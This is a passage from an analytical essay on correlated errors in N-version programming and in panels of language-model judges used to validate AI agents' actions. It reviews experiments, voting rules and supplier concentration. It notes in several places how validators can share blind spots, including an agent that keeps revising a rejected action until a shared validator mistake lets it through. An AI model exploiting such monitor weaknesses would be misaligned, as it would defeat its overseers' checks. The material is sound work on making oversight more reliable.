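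Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students blamed the results on casual working methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method much like the one Avizienis favoured, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. According to the reply, voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate in both experiments, from 0.07% for a single program to 0.004% in Knight and Leveson's and from 0.6% to 0.02% in NASA's.

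### The repetition with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code by themselves. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, with one attempt for each of the 69 combinations. Forty-eight attempts produced a program that passed the 200-test screen. Most of the others never produced the required program or crashed at once, and only four gave wrong answers.

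Of the 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent system made little difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same system.

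The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A single geometric mistake appears to be the cause. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program must find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. For three points almost in a line, the circumcircle can be much larger. The points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5. The mistake affects so few inputs that a program with this mistake had about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

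Ron and colleagues then tried a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. Much of the drop in the average comes from one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined. Two better programs almost always outvote it. Without that program, the published counts imply that the average would fall from about 173 failures to about 123. The failures that remain after voting come almost entirely from the circle mistake, which at least two of the three programs share in 31% of groups.

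The table compares the two experiments. The figures for independent groups of three follow from the individual failure rates.

| Failures per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 | 387 |
| Majority of three, on average | about 40 | 131 |
| Majority of three, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
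| The same, if independent | about 127 | 115 |

Voting reduced failures less for the agents than for the students, even though the average agent's program was better. The experiment used only one specification, so it's hard to know whether that would hold for others. If the agents had happened to get the circle right, they would have looked close to independent. The specification has been public since 1986, so some models may have been trained on it or on solutions to it.

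### A test on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They used three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at every combination of problem, language and prompt. The researchers chose problems that were neither trivial nor nearly impossible for models, and they discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests.

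For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, independence predicts F₁F₂/T shared failures. Their Z statistic is

Z = (observed shared failures − F₁F₂/T) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)))

The denominator of Z is the standard deviation of the number of shared failures under independence. Suppose two programs each fail four of ten tests. If the failures are independent, the expected number shared is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Z is 1.75 if the programs share three failures and 3 if they share all four.

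The mean Z was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. That rise overstates the change in correlation because Z equals phi multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests but about 21 edge cases on average. Phi rose from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. Z is also calculated as if all the tests in a group were equally hard, so shared difficulty counts as dependence.

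Nogueira and colleagues measure how much correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is the gain from voting divided by the gain that independent failures would have given. They count a program, or a group of programs, as correct only if it passes every test for a problem. Suppose three programs are each correct on 88% of problems, and their majority would solve 93% if their failures were independent. If the majority actually solves 90%, voting has gained two percentage points instead of five, and the effectiveness is 0.4.

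Across all combinations, effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The next table shows how effectiveness depended on what the group had in common.

| What the programs shared | Three, shared | Three, mixed | Five, shared | Five, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
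| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models therefore helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and groups of five drawn from them reached an effectiveness of 0.69. With two of the weaker models, Ministral 3 and a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a vote among five did slightly worse than the average member.

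But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. The study did not include the largest frontier models, so this result may not hold for them. (Whether stronger models make more correlated errors is a matter of dispute.)

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs with different failure records often had the same underlying fault. On one problem about connected regions in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored the layout. Validators whose failures correlate weakly on a small probe set may therefore still share a weakness that could make them fail together on other items.

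### How voting can help without independence

The two 2026 studies seem to reach different conclusions. Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with coding agents a useful engineering strategy, while Nogueira and colleagues conclude that models are not independent enough for it. Much of the difference comes from what they count. Ron and colleagues average the number of failing inputs, which improves greatly when voting overrides one very bad program, whereas Nogueira and colleagues ask whether a program has any failures.

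The second measure brings Ron and colleagues' results close to those of Nogueira and colleagues. In Ron and colleagues' counts, the share of failure-free programs was 56%, and voting raised it to 68%. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to about 89%. The redundancy effectiveness is therefore about 0.37, compared with the 0.43 that Nogueira and colleagues found for groups of three.

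Redundancy can thus remove most failures even when programs' failures are far from independent. Voting removed two-thirds of the average agent program's failures, but groups of three still failed over 400 times as often as they would have if their members had failed independently. An operator could reasonably use such a group to improve on an average program, but anyone who assumed independence to show that the group was safe would underestimate its failure rate by that same factor.

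The circle mistake affected only 18 of the 48 programs, so voting in larger groups would have reduced its effect, but slowly. A majority of the programs share the mistake in 31% of groups of three and 27% of groups of five.

A single good program can still be a better choice than a vote among several. None of the 11 admitted programs written by Codex failed on any input, so no vote could have improved on them. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the strongest single model before paying for several. Voting is most useful when the user can't tell in advance which program is bad.

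### Shared specifications

All the programmers in each experiment worked from one specification, so a mistake or gap in it could mislead all of them. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed in their specification, and they thought none of the shared faults came from any that remained. Ron and colleagues put more blame on the specification, but their analysis supports this only in part. The circle mistake was an error in implementing a condition that the specification states clearly enough. They did find a real ambiguity in two other conditions, where the text doesn't say which of two equivalent angles to compare. Because of the required rounding, the two comparisons give different answers in borderline cases.

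It is hard to say how much a shared specification contributes in general. In Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), which compares the two experiments, the author knows of no published study that tests this. Such a study would need several specifications written separately. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment with specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote all three.

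For validators, the specification is the policy they enforce. Ghanem points out that an ensemble of any size still judges against a specification it did not write and cannot question. If the policy for the database agent does not require live restore points to be kept, every validator may approve their deletion, and a more diverse panel may do no better. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) warns of a related problem with models that write programs, which may fill a gap in their instructions instead of asking about it.

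Ambiguous wording may be less dangerous than an omission, because models don't always misread it the same way. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested models on 5,216 ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks, and repeated attempts at the same task often produced incompatible programs. A split vote among validators can therefore be a sign that the policy needs rewriting, even when the majority is right.

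### From writing programs to judging outputs

The main lesson for validators is that producing them separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. Using different vendors reduces the overlap in their failures somewhat, but giving one model different prompts probably reduces it very little. Panels whose members differ only in their assigned roles therefore probably gain little independence, although these experiments did not test such roles.

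The result about the best single model applies only to majority votes, in which two weak programs can overrule a strong one. Where any validator can veto an action, adding a validator cannot increase the number of misses. Some early two-program systems worked this way, including the railway signalling around Gothenburg that Knight and Leveson describe, in which the lights turn red whenever the two programs disagree. Among the 48 agent programs, 14% of pairs share the circle mistake, so it would get past a random pair under this rule less than half as often as it would get past a majority of three.

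However, validators have fewer ways to disagree. Two faulty programs may give different wrong answers, which reveals that something is wrong, but two validators that both miss a flaw will both return "accept". Even when several wrong answers are available, models tend to choose the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

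The programmers in these experiments never saw one another's code, but a validator sees the work it judges and can be misled by it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote formal specifications, which a proof tool then used to check programs. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes wrote a specification that matched the faulty code instead of the stated requirement, and the tool accepted the program. Several validators could make the same kind of error even if they would have written quite different programs. Having each validator work out what a correct action would look like before it sees the proposal might reduce this risk.

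Tests may also miss shared faults if the test writers make the same mistakes as the programmers. Knight and Leveson's reply cites an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the errors of models writing tests were tightly clustered, while those of human test writers were widely spread. If a model wrote the tests for a rule-based validator, it may have passed on its blind spots.

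The experiments with the missile program used random inputs. The circle mistake affected 419 inputs in a million, which is rare enough to seem harmless in many uses. An attacker who knew about it could choose one of those inputs every time. An AI agent that keeps revising a rejected action until the validators accept it could also happen upon a mistake they share, without knowing that it exists. Failure rates measured on random inputs are therefore likely to understate how often validators fail together when a person or program is searching for items that pass.

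## Experiments with panels of language-model judges

Two early tests of language-model panels, both from 2024, were encouraging. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked three small models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) whether a model's answer to a question contained the reference answer, and took the majority verdict. On all three sets of questions, the panel agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4, then the usual judge, did, and it cost less than a seventh as much to run.

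GPT-4 was a weak baseline, however. On one set its kappa was 0.627, while each of the three small models scored at least 0.726 alone. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of comparing two texts, and an instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725. The panel scored 0.763. It did not beat its own best member by more than 0.014 on any set, and on one set Haiku alone did slightly better.

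Naik (2024), in *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 78 exam questions, which Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then each answered. A question passed only if all three models agreed. Of the original questions, 73.1% were sound, compared with 95.6% of the 45 that passed. The check rejected 19 sound questions and passed two flawed ones. However, only about 20 questions were flawed (the published counts imply 21 in one place and 16 in another), and one of the validators had written them, so the test can't show how often three separate models would miss the same flaw.

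### Agreement on wrong answers

Larger studies soon found that models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if the models had guessed at random among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

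Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models also sometimes agree on an answer marked wrong because the answer key is at fault. Bradley's *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same option marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or several options were right. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they are far too few to explain Kim and colleagues' averages.

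Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much more two models agree when they share a developer or a base architecture. In the larger collection, an average pair that shared neither chose the same option on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. In the smaller collection, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Most of the agreement therefore remains when an operator changes vendor. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

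This kind of agreement matters most for a validator that works out its own answer and compares it with the builder's. If both make the same mistake, the validator accepts the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

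For validators that only accept or reject, the measure leaves out the most important quantity, which is how often both are wrong at once.

### Judges and models that resemble them

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both kinds of overlap in one measure, which they call CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement":

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

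A model usually gives every option some probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is the same average chance for two independent models that are as accurate as the original pair and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If the original models give the right option average probabilities a and b, and every question has m options, expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1).

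Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each and are always certain of their choice. Each gets 80 right. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on ten, and on eight of those ten they choose the same wrong option. Observed agreement is 0.78, and expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 0.653, so CAPA is 0.127/0.347, or 0.37. If the models had chosen different wrong options on all ten questions, CAPA would be only 0.13. Phi, the correlation between their errors, would be 0.375 in both cases. With only two possible verdicts, there is just one way to be wrong, so CAPA and phi are the same for equally accurate validators that are always certain.

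Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key, and measured similarity from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice versions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

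The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the similarity between the judge and the evaluated model. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a good model resembles a good judge and also deserves a high score. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the evaluated model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Judges also favoured similar models from other developers. An operator who avoids using a model to check its own work may therefore still have a lenient validator if the two models make similar mistakes.

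### How many votes a panel is worth

Those two studies mostly measured how models answer questions, whereas Kohli studied a panel of judges. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The main set, MNLI, had 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli treated the most common label for each pair as the right answer.

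The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time.

To allow for shared difficulty, Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups according to how much people disagreed about them, and measured each judge's pattern of errors in each group. Kohli then simulated judges with the same patterns whose errors were independent. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among pairs in the same group, which kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between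 judges. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Neither test accounts for pairs that are hard for models in general but not for people.

Some of the judges' errors may also reflect disagreement among the people who labeled the pairs. If 50 people choose one label and 40 choose another, Kohli counts a judge that sides with the 40 as wrong, though it has hardly made a mistake. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the group that people disagreed about most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

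Still, contested labels can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes. Kohli also tested the nine judges on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses and the right answer is fixed in advance. They were worth only 1.99 votes on this task, which is closer to a validator's job.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, took a different approach to contested labels. They compared the share of votes each label received from a larger panel of 32 judges with the share it received from people, so they didn't have to decide which label was correct. On three sets of language-inference items, the panel matched the human shares as closely as 2.3, 3.4 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would. They estimate that adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about four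 people. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were worth about two votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges were.

Kohli reports that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models, but this comparison may overstate how independent people are. The calculation treated annotators as interchangeable, drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of 100, so it can't show how much a particular group of people with similar habits would err together. More importantly, the most common human label is defined as the right answer, so people as a group can never be wrong on an item, while the models can all be wrong together.

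In Kohli's panel, knowing whether two judges shared a developer did little to predict how strongly they correlated. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the rest. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest, 0.16, was between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Both pairs were from different developers. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

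Prompts mattered little in a larger experiment too. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models from different developers checked 12,726 product descriptions. If a listing mentions a "silver finish", the claim that the colour is silver is correct, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and a claim about the weight cannot be verified. Each model used three prompts, making 21 judges. The mean error correlation was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Three judges from three developers, all with the same prompt, were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

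Running the same model repeatedly with the same prompt helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a test designed to mislead judges choosing the better of two responses. Repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five verdicts were worth about 1.04 independent votes. For MiniMax models, with correlations of around 0.7, five verdicts were worth about 1.3. Increasing the jury from one verdict to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. That model is a poor test of voting, because a majority vote among independent voters who are each right less than half the time becomes less accurate as voters are added. But the correlations for the better models also suggest that repeating verdicts helps little.

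Yang and colleagues also tested juries of different models that all received the same prompt. These juries were less accurate than they would have been with independent errors, so mixing model families did not make the errors independent. The table compares the correlations from these experiments, but only their general order is informative because the tasks differ.

| What two judges have in common | Mean error correlation | Source |
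|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt | 0.66 to 0.97 | Yang and colleagues |
| Model, with different prompts | 0.53 | Scarinci and colleagues |
| Developer, with different models | 0.44 | Kohli |
| Neither model nor developer | 0.34 to 0.39 | Scarinci and colleagues; Kohli |

### Why some panels beat their best member

Scarinci and colleagues' panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for its best judge. Kohli's panel matched its best judge on MNLI and did worse on the other three sets. Correlation can't be the main reason for this difference, because it was almost the same in both studies.

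The accuracy of the judges explains part of the difference between the two panels' results. In Kohli's study, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time on MNLI, and voting gained 4.5 points over that average. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, the average judge was right 88.0% of the time on SynthAVE, and voting gained 7.2 points. The best judge in each study was about four points above the average, so Kohli's panel did about as well as its best judge, while Scarinci and colleagues' panel did better than its best judge.

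Li and Hai's hidden-score model, described earlier, predicts roughly this pattern. With an average error rate of 32.5% and Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the model predicts that even a very large panel would be wrong on about 28% of items, which is what Kohli found with nine judges. With an error rate of 12% and a correlation of 0.36, as in SynthAVE, the predicted panel error rate is about 7%. Voting therefore removes about a seventh of the average judge's errors in the first case and about two-fifths in the second. When judges are often wrong, there are more items that most of them get wrong together, and a majority vote can't correct those.

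SynthAVE's panel erred on 4.8% of items, even fewer than this prediction, probably because the labels favoured it. An algorithm had generated each product description with an intended label. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without further review if most of the panel agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the products. On all of these, the panel counts as right and any dissenting judge as wrong. This scoring misses errors that most of the panel shared with the algorithm, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.36.

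Scarinci and colleagues estimated the size of this problem by having an annotator check 400 of those products. The majority was wrong on 12, and the judges had been divided on all 12. Weighted for how common divided votes were, this result implies that about 2.1% of all the products were mislabelled, which would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. If the best judge was right on half of the mislabelled products, its accuracy would stay at 92.1%, and the panel's lead would shrink from three points to one. The best judge would have to be right on about three-quarters of them to overtake the panel. The panel probably did beat its best member, but by less than the published three points.

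A panel is more likely to do worse than its best member when that member is much better than the rest. On SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote only 77.7%, because weaker judges outvoted Claude. An operator who knew this in advance would use Claude alone. But the best judge on MNLI was Qwen3-32B, and Yang and colleagues found a different best judge on each of the three sets where judges compared pairs of responses. As with programs, voting is therefore most useful when an operator can't tell in advance which judge will be best.

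### Other ways to combine the votes

A better rule might recover some of any information that a simple majority wastes, and Kohli tested three alternatives on the same votes. The first, the Dawid–Skene method, does not require known correct answers. It starts with provisional labels, such as those of the majority, and uses them to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to judges that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the labels settle. The method assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed, so judges that share a mistake can look reliable because they agree with one another.

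The second alternative weights each judge's vote by its accuracy, and the third gives less weight to judges who make the same errors as others. Both need correct answers to set the weights, so Kohli calculated the weights on some items and tested them on the rest. AlphaNLI in the table is a set of items that ask judges to choose the better of two explanations for an event.

| Percentage right | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
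|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights by correlation | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Weighting votes by accuracy changed little, because the judges on MNLI were all between 64% and 72% accurate and their votes still counted almost equally. Weighting by correlation helped on three datasets and hurt on the fourth. One risk of correlation weighting is that a judge can differ from the others simply because it is worse.

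The number of effective votes doesn't limit a panel's accuracy, so Kohli goes further than the results allow in concluding that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth 2.2. On three of the four sets, a scheme that gave all the weight to the best judge would have closed between a third and almost half of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. This scheme needs labelled examples, but so do two of the methods Kohli tested.

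CARE, a more elaborate method by Zhao and colleagues, tries to separate the quality of a response from other influences that affect several judges at once, which could include a preference for long answers. Kohli cites a reduction in aggregation error of up to 25% for CARE and expects it to face the same limit as the other methods, but did not test it.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that when a panel averages numerical scores, a single corrupted judge can distort the result without limit, and they propose a more robust way of combining scores. Their method protects against one faulty judge, but much less against an error that most judges share. It is also less needed when judges vote to accept or reject, because a faulty judge can then change only one vote.

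Changing the voting threshold is more relevant to validators, because judges often make one kind of error more than the other. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the sound feedback but rejected less than 25% of the flawed feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the flawed feedback. When four rejections out of 14 were enough to block an item, the panel rejected 30.9% of the flawed feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the sound feedback.

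If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were flawed, about the proportion in the study, that veto would catch 23 of them instead of 14, but it would also reject about 42 sound ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would catch 40 but reject about 150 sound ones. Even with the veto, the panel missed more than two-thirds of the flawed pieces because nearly all its members tended to accept feedback. Jain and colleagues also needed labelled examples to find that four was the best threshold.

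Nearly 10% of the judges' outputs in the study did not fit the required format, which left verdicts missing. The majority rule needed eight acceptances, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. As a result, the panel's estimates of how much feedback was sound were off by as much as 14.8 points. Repairing most of the outputs reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. The veto was hardly affected because it counts rejections.

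Jain and colleagues estimated the share of sound feedback more accurately by correcting for each judge's known bias. A judge that accepts 96% of sound items and 75% of flawed ones will accept 94.4% of a collection that is 92.5% sound, so anyone who knows the first two rates can calculate the 92.5% from the 94.4%. With labels for five models' feedback, the largest error was 1.2 percentage points. This correction helps in choosing a model to deploy, but a validator can't use it to decide which particular items to block.

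Letting the judges debate does not clearly help either. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3-4B, which was right 61.7% of the time, with the much stronger GLM-5.1. The pair reached 89.7% after discussion, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so Qwen3-4B may have adopted its verdicts. The software also replaced unreadable verdicts with default ones without recording how often.

### Whether stronger models share more errors

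Both large studies from 2025 found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so choosing better models may not make a panel's errors more diverse. In Kim and colleagues' smaller collection, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on an additional 13.5% of the questions both got wrong, a much larger effect than sharing a developer had. In the larger collection, the increase was 5 percentage points. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both tests. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

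In Nogueira and colleagues' results for code, by contrast, the most reliable model, GPT-OSS, belonged to the pair with the least correlated failures.

Part of the disagreement may come from wrong answer keys. Suppose that 3% of the questions in a test have a wrong key, and that every model gives the true answer to them. These questions would make up 7.5% of the apparent errors of models marked wrong on 40% of the test, but half of the apparent errors of models marked wrong on 6%. Because the models all agree on these questions, stronger models would appear to share more errors even if their real errors overlapped no more than those of weaker models. Tests that score answers by running a program are less prone to this problem. Jo and colleagues' objection that a baseline exaggerates similarity if it ignores question difficulty also applies to both 2025 studies.

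Li and colleagues also found clear redundancy among strong judges. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, swapping judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy for judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. This made the errors 25% to 56% more diverse, by a measure that counts how many separate patterns they follow. Accuracy also rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but gains that small need confirmation on new items.

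Stronger judges can be the better choice even when their errors are more correlated. Two validators that each miss 20% of flawed items, with a phi of 0.3, jointly miss 8.8%. Two that each miss 5%, with a phi of 0.6, jointly miss 3.1%. The stronger pair is safer, although its joint misses are about 12 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent, compared with about twice for the weaker pair. An operator who moves to better models should therefore expect fewer joint misses, but not nearly as few as multiplying the individual miss rates would give.

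In September 2026, Sánchez (2026) tested the flagship models of six companies, the newest models in any of these experiments, for *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 41 questions by searching a large folder of financial documents. Their mean error correlation was 0.43, slightly higher than among Kohli's older judges. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were answered incorrectly by four or more of the six.

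Those figures depended heavily on the grading. The automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as a date in a different format. Under a provisional corrected grading, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the share of questions that most of the models got wrong fell to 14%. The six models would be worth 1.9 independent votes at the original correlation and 2.9 at the corrected one. Sánchez treats neither correlation as a reliable estimate, and the models were answering questions, not acting as judges. But their errors were positively correlated under both gradings, so the problem persists in the newest models.

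## What the supply of models has in common

Sánchez's six flagship models came from six companies, but their errors were correlated, probably in part because companies use much of the same data and many of the same methods.

### How many suppliers there are

In October 2026, three companies had models at or near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

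A panel can therefore include three vendors without losing much quality, but a fourth or fifth member has to come from further down the list. Many of the candidates are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different ranking, from the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the top four models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open.

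Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary by task. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached, and got 93 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters for validators that have to recognise hostile commands. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months. An analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), puts it at four to seven months.

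A somewhat weaker model can be the better second validator. Suppose two closed models each miss 10% of flawed items and their errors have a phi of 0.5, so they jointly miss 5.5%. Replacing either one with an open model that misses 14% would lower the joint miss rate if the phi between the new pair's errors were below about 0.39. At a phi of 0.3, the new pair would jointly miss 4.5%. Only a test can show whether a real open model meets that condition.

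The suppliers are also concentrated in two countries. American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Kimi and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open model in Barry's cybersecurity comparison, are both Chinese, so an operator that can't use Chinese models has even fewer alternatives.

Official figures on actual use are older and come mostly from finance. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for risks to the financial system, collected several surveys in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). In the British survey, the three most popular model providers made up 44% of the providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters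 of cloud use. Outside suppliers implemented a third of all AI applications, up from 17%. These are shares of what firms named, so they don't show how much each model is used.

Demand may have spread out since then. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, AI industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models became good enough for much paid coding and agent work only in summer 2026.

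### Six things that validators can share

Counting vendors captures only part of what two validators may have in common. Ghanem calls everything that shapes a model's errors its "generative substrate" and divides it into six dimensions, on each of which two validators can overlap to different degrees. The last column of the table follows Ghanem's view that changing vendor reduces overlap in the training procedure and part of the lineage, but in little else.

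| Dimension | What two validators may share | Does a different vendor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training text, code and documentation | Little |
| Lineage | Base weights, a teacher model or an architecture | Partly |
| Training procedure and vendor | Feedback data, safety training and benchmarks | Mostly |
| Tools and context | Instructions, retrieved documents and scanners | No |
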